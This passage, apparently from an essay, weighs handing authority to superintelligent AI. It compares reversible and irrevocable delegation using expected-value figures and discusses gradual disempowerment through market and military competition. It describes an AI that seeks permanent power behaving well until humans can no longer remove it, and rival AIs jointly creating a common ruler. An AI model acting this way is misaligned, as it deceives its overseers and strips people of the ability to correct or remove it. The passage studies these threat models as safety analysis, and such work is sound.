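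Mowshowitz doesn't regard a handover as a good solution either, but claims that its opponents have no stable alternative. He thinks every other plan he has seen is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligent AI. He discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a critic of long-range AI strategy, to use aligned AIs to monitor the others and stay ahead of dangerous ones. Mowshowitz objects that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce a limit.

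This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to build superintelligence and keep people in charge of it, but it isn't an argument that a handover would go well. Even an unstable arrangement has some value if it lasts 20 years, because people could use that time to look for a better one. The exception is also large, since people can still decide not to build such systems, though they would have to solve the arms race first.

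### Delegation that people can take back

Much of the disagreement depends on whether people could take authority back after delegating it. They could if they can notice that the delegation is going badly, have the right to end it, and can manage without the AI afterwards. A hospital that lets an AI read scans but keeps its radiologists can return to human readings within a day. If it dismisses the radiologists and medical schools stop training new ones, the hospital still has the right to switch the AI off, but patients would die because nobody could read their scans.

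A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a good AI ruler would bring a benefit of 10 units a year for 50 years, and a bad one would cause a loss of 50 units a year. If the chance of a bad one is 10%, an irrevocable handover is worth

0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 2,500 = 200

If people could recognise a bad ruler after a year and remove it, the loss would be only 50 units in total, and the value would be

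0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 50 = 445

The irrevocable handover stops being worthwhile once the chance of a bad ruler exceeds about 17%, but the reversible one would still be worth trying at 90%.

These figures are based on the assumption that a bad ruler would reveal itself within a year. An AI that wanted permanent power would have a strong reason to behave well until people could no longer remove it, so a successful trial is weaker evidence about a permanent transfer than it looks. The comparison with cars is also limited, because a regulator can recall an automated car that turns out to be dangerous. A good safety record is therefore enough to justify letting the car drive, but a permanent transfer of power would need much stronger evidence because nobody could correct the mistake.

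Someone might still want an irrevocable transfer, because a ruler that people can dismiss can't guarantee that it will enforce a treaty for a century, and because a future dictator might take back control of the AI and use it against everyone else. But people could try to deal with both problems through constitutions and treaties that are hard to change, while keeping the power to remove the AI.

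### How competition could make it permanent

People might lose the ability to take authority back without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that reason to serve people weakens, even if no AI seeks power.

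Competition can shift authority to AI even if no company changes its policy. Suppose companies that let AI make their final decisions have 10% of an industry's sales, and companies where people decide have the rest. If the AI-run companies' sales grow by 20% a year relative to the others', they will have half the market after 12 years and 81% after 20. If a tenth of the people who know how to make those decisions also leave the profession each year and nobody replaces them, only 12% will remain after 20 years, and the change could become permanent without anyone having voted for that.

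A government could require a human to approve important decisions, but Kulveit and colleagues expect pressure in one part of society to spread to others. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. This weakens the rules, which increases the companies' profits further. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies also has less to lose if its citizens are poor or angry.

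Countries often have no government above them to impose a rule. Amodei said in February that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. Each side could reason this way, and once both had weapons that reacted in seconds, neither could safely put a person back in charge of its own. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who makes a similar point about organisations. Roon thinks that whatever their original goals, organisations end up speeding up the arrival of AI and giving more of themselves to it.

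Ball's evidence about jobs counts against a fast handover of authority. Societies also keep some decisions in human hands even when this is considerably less efficient, as many countries do by using juries of untrained citizens. And companies could stay able to take work back from AI by practising, much as ships hold lifeboat drills. A bank that ran without AI for one week a year would find out whether its staff still could, and would lose about 2% of its AI's working time. It would be at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't do the same, so these drills would probably require a law, or a treaty in the case of armies.

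Competition could also take authority from people and divide it among many AIs running rival companies and states. A single authority might still emerge later, perhaps because most institutions already relied on copies of one model that acted together, or because the rival AIs agreed to create a common ruler to end their arms races.
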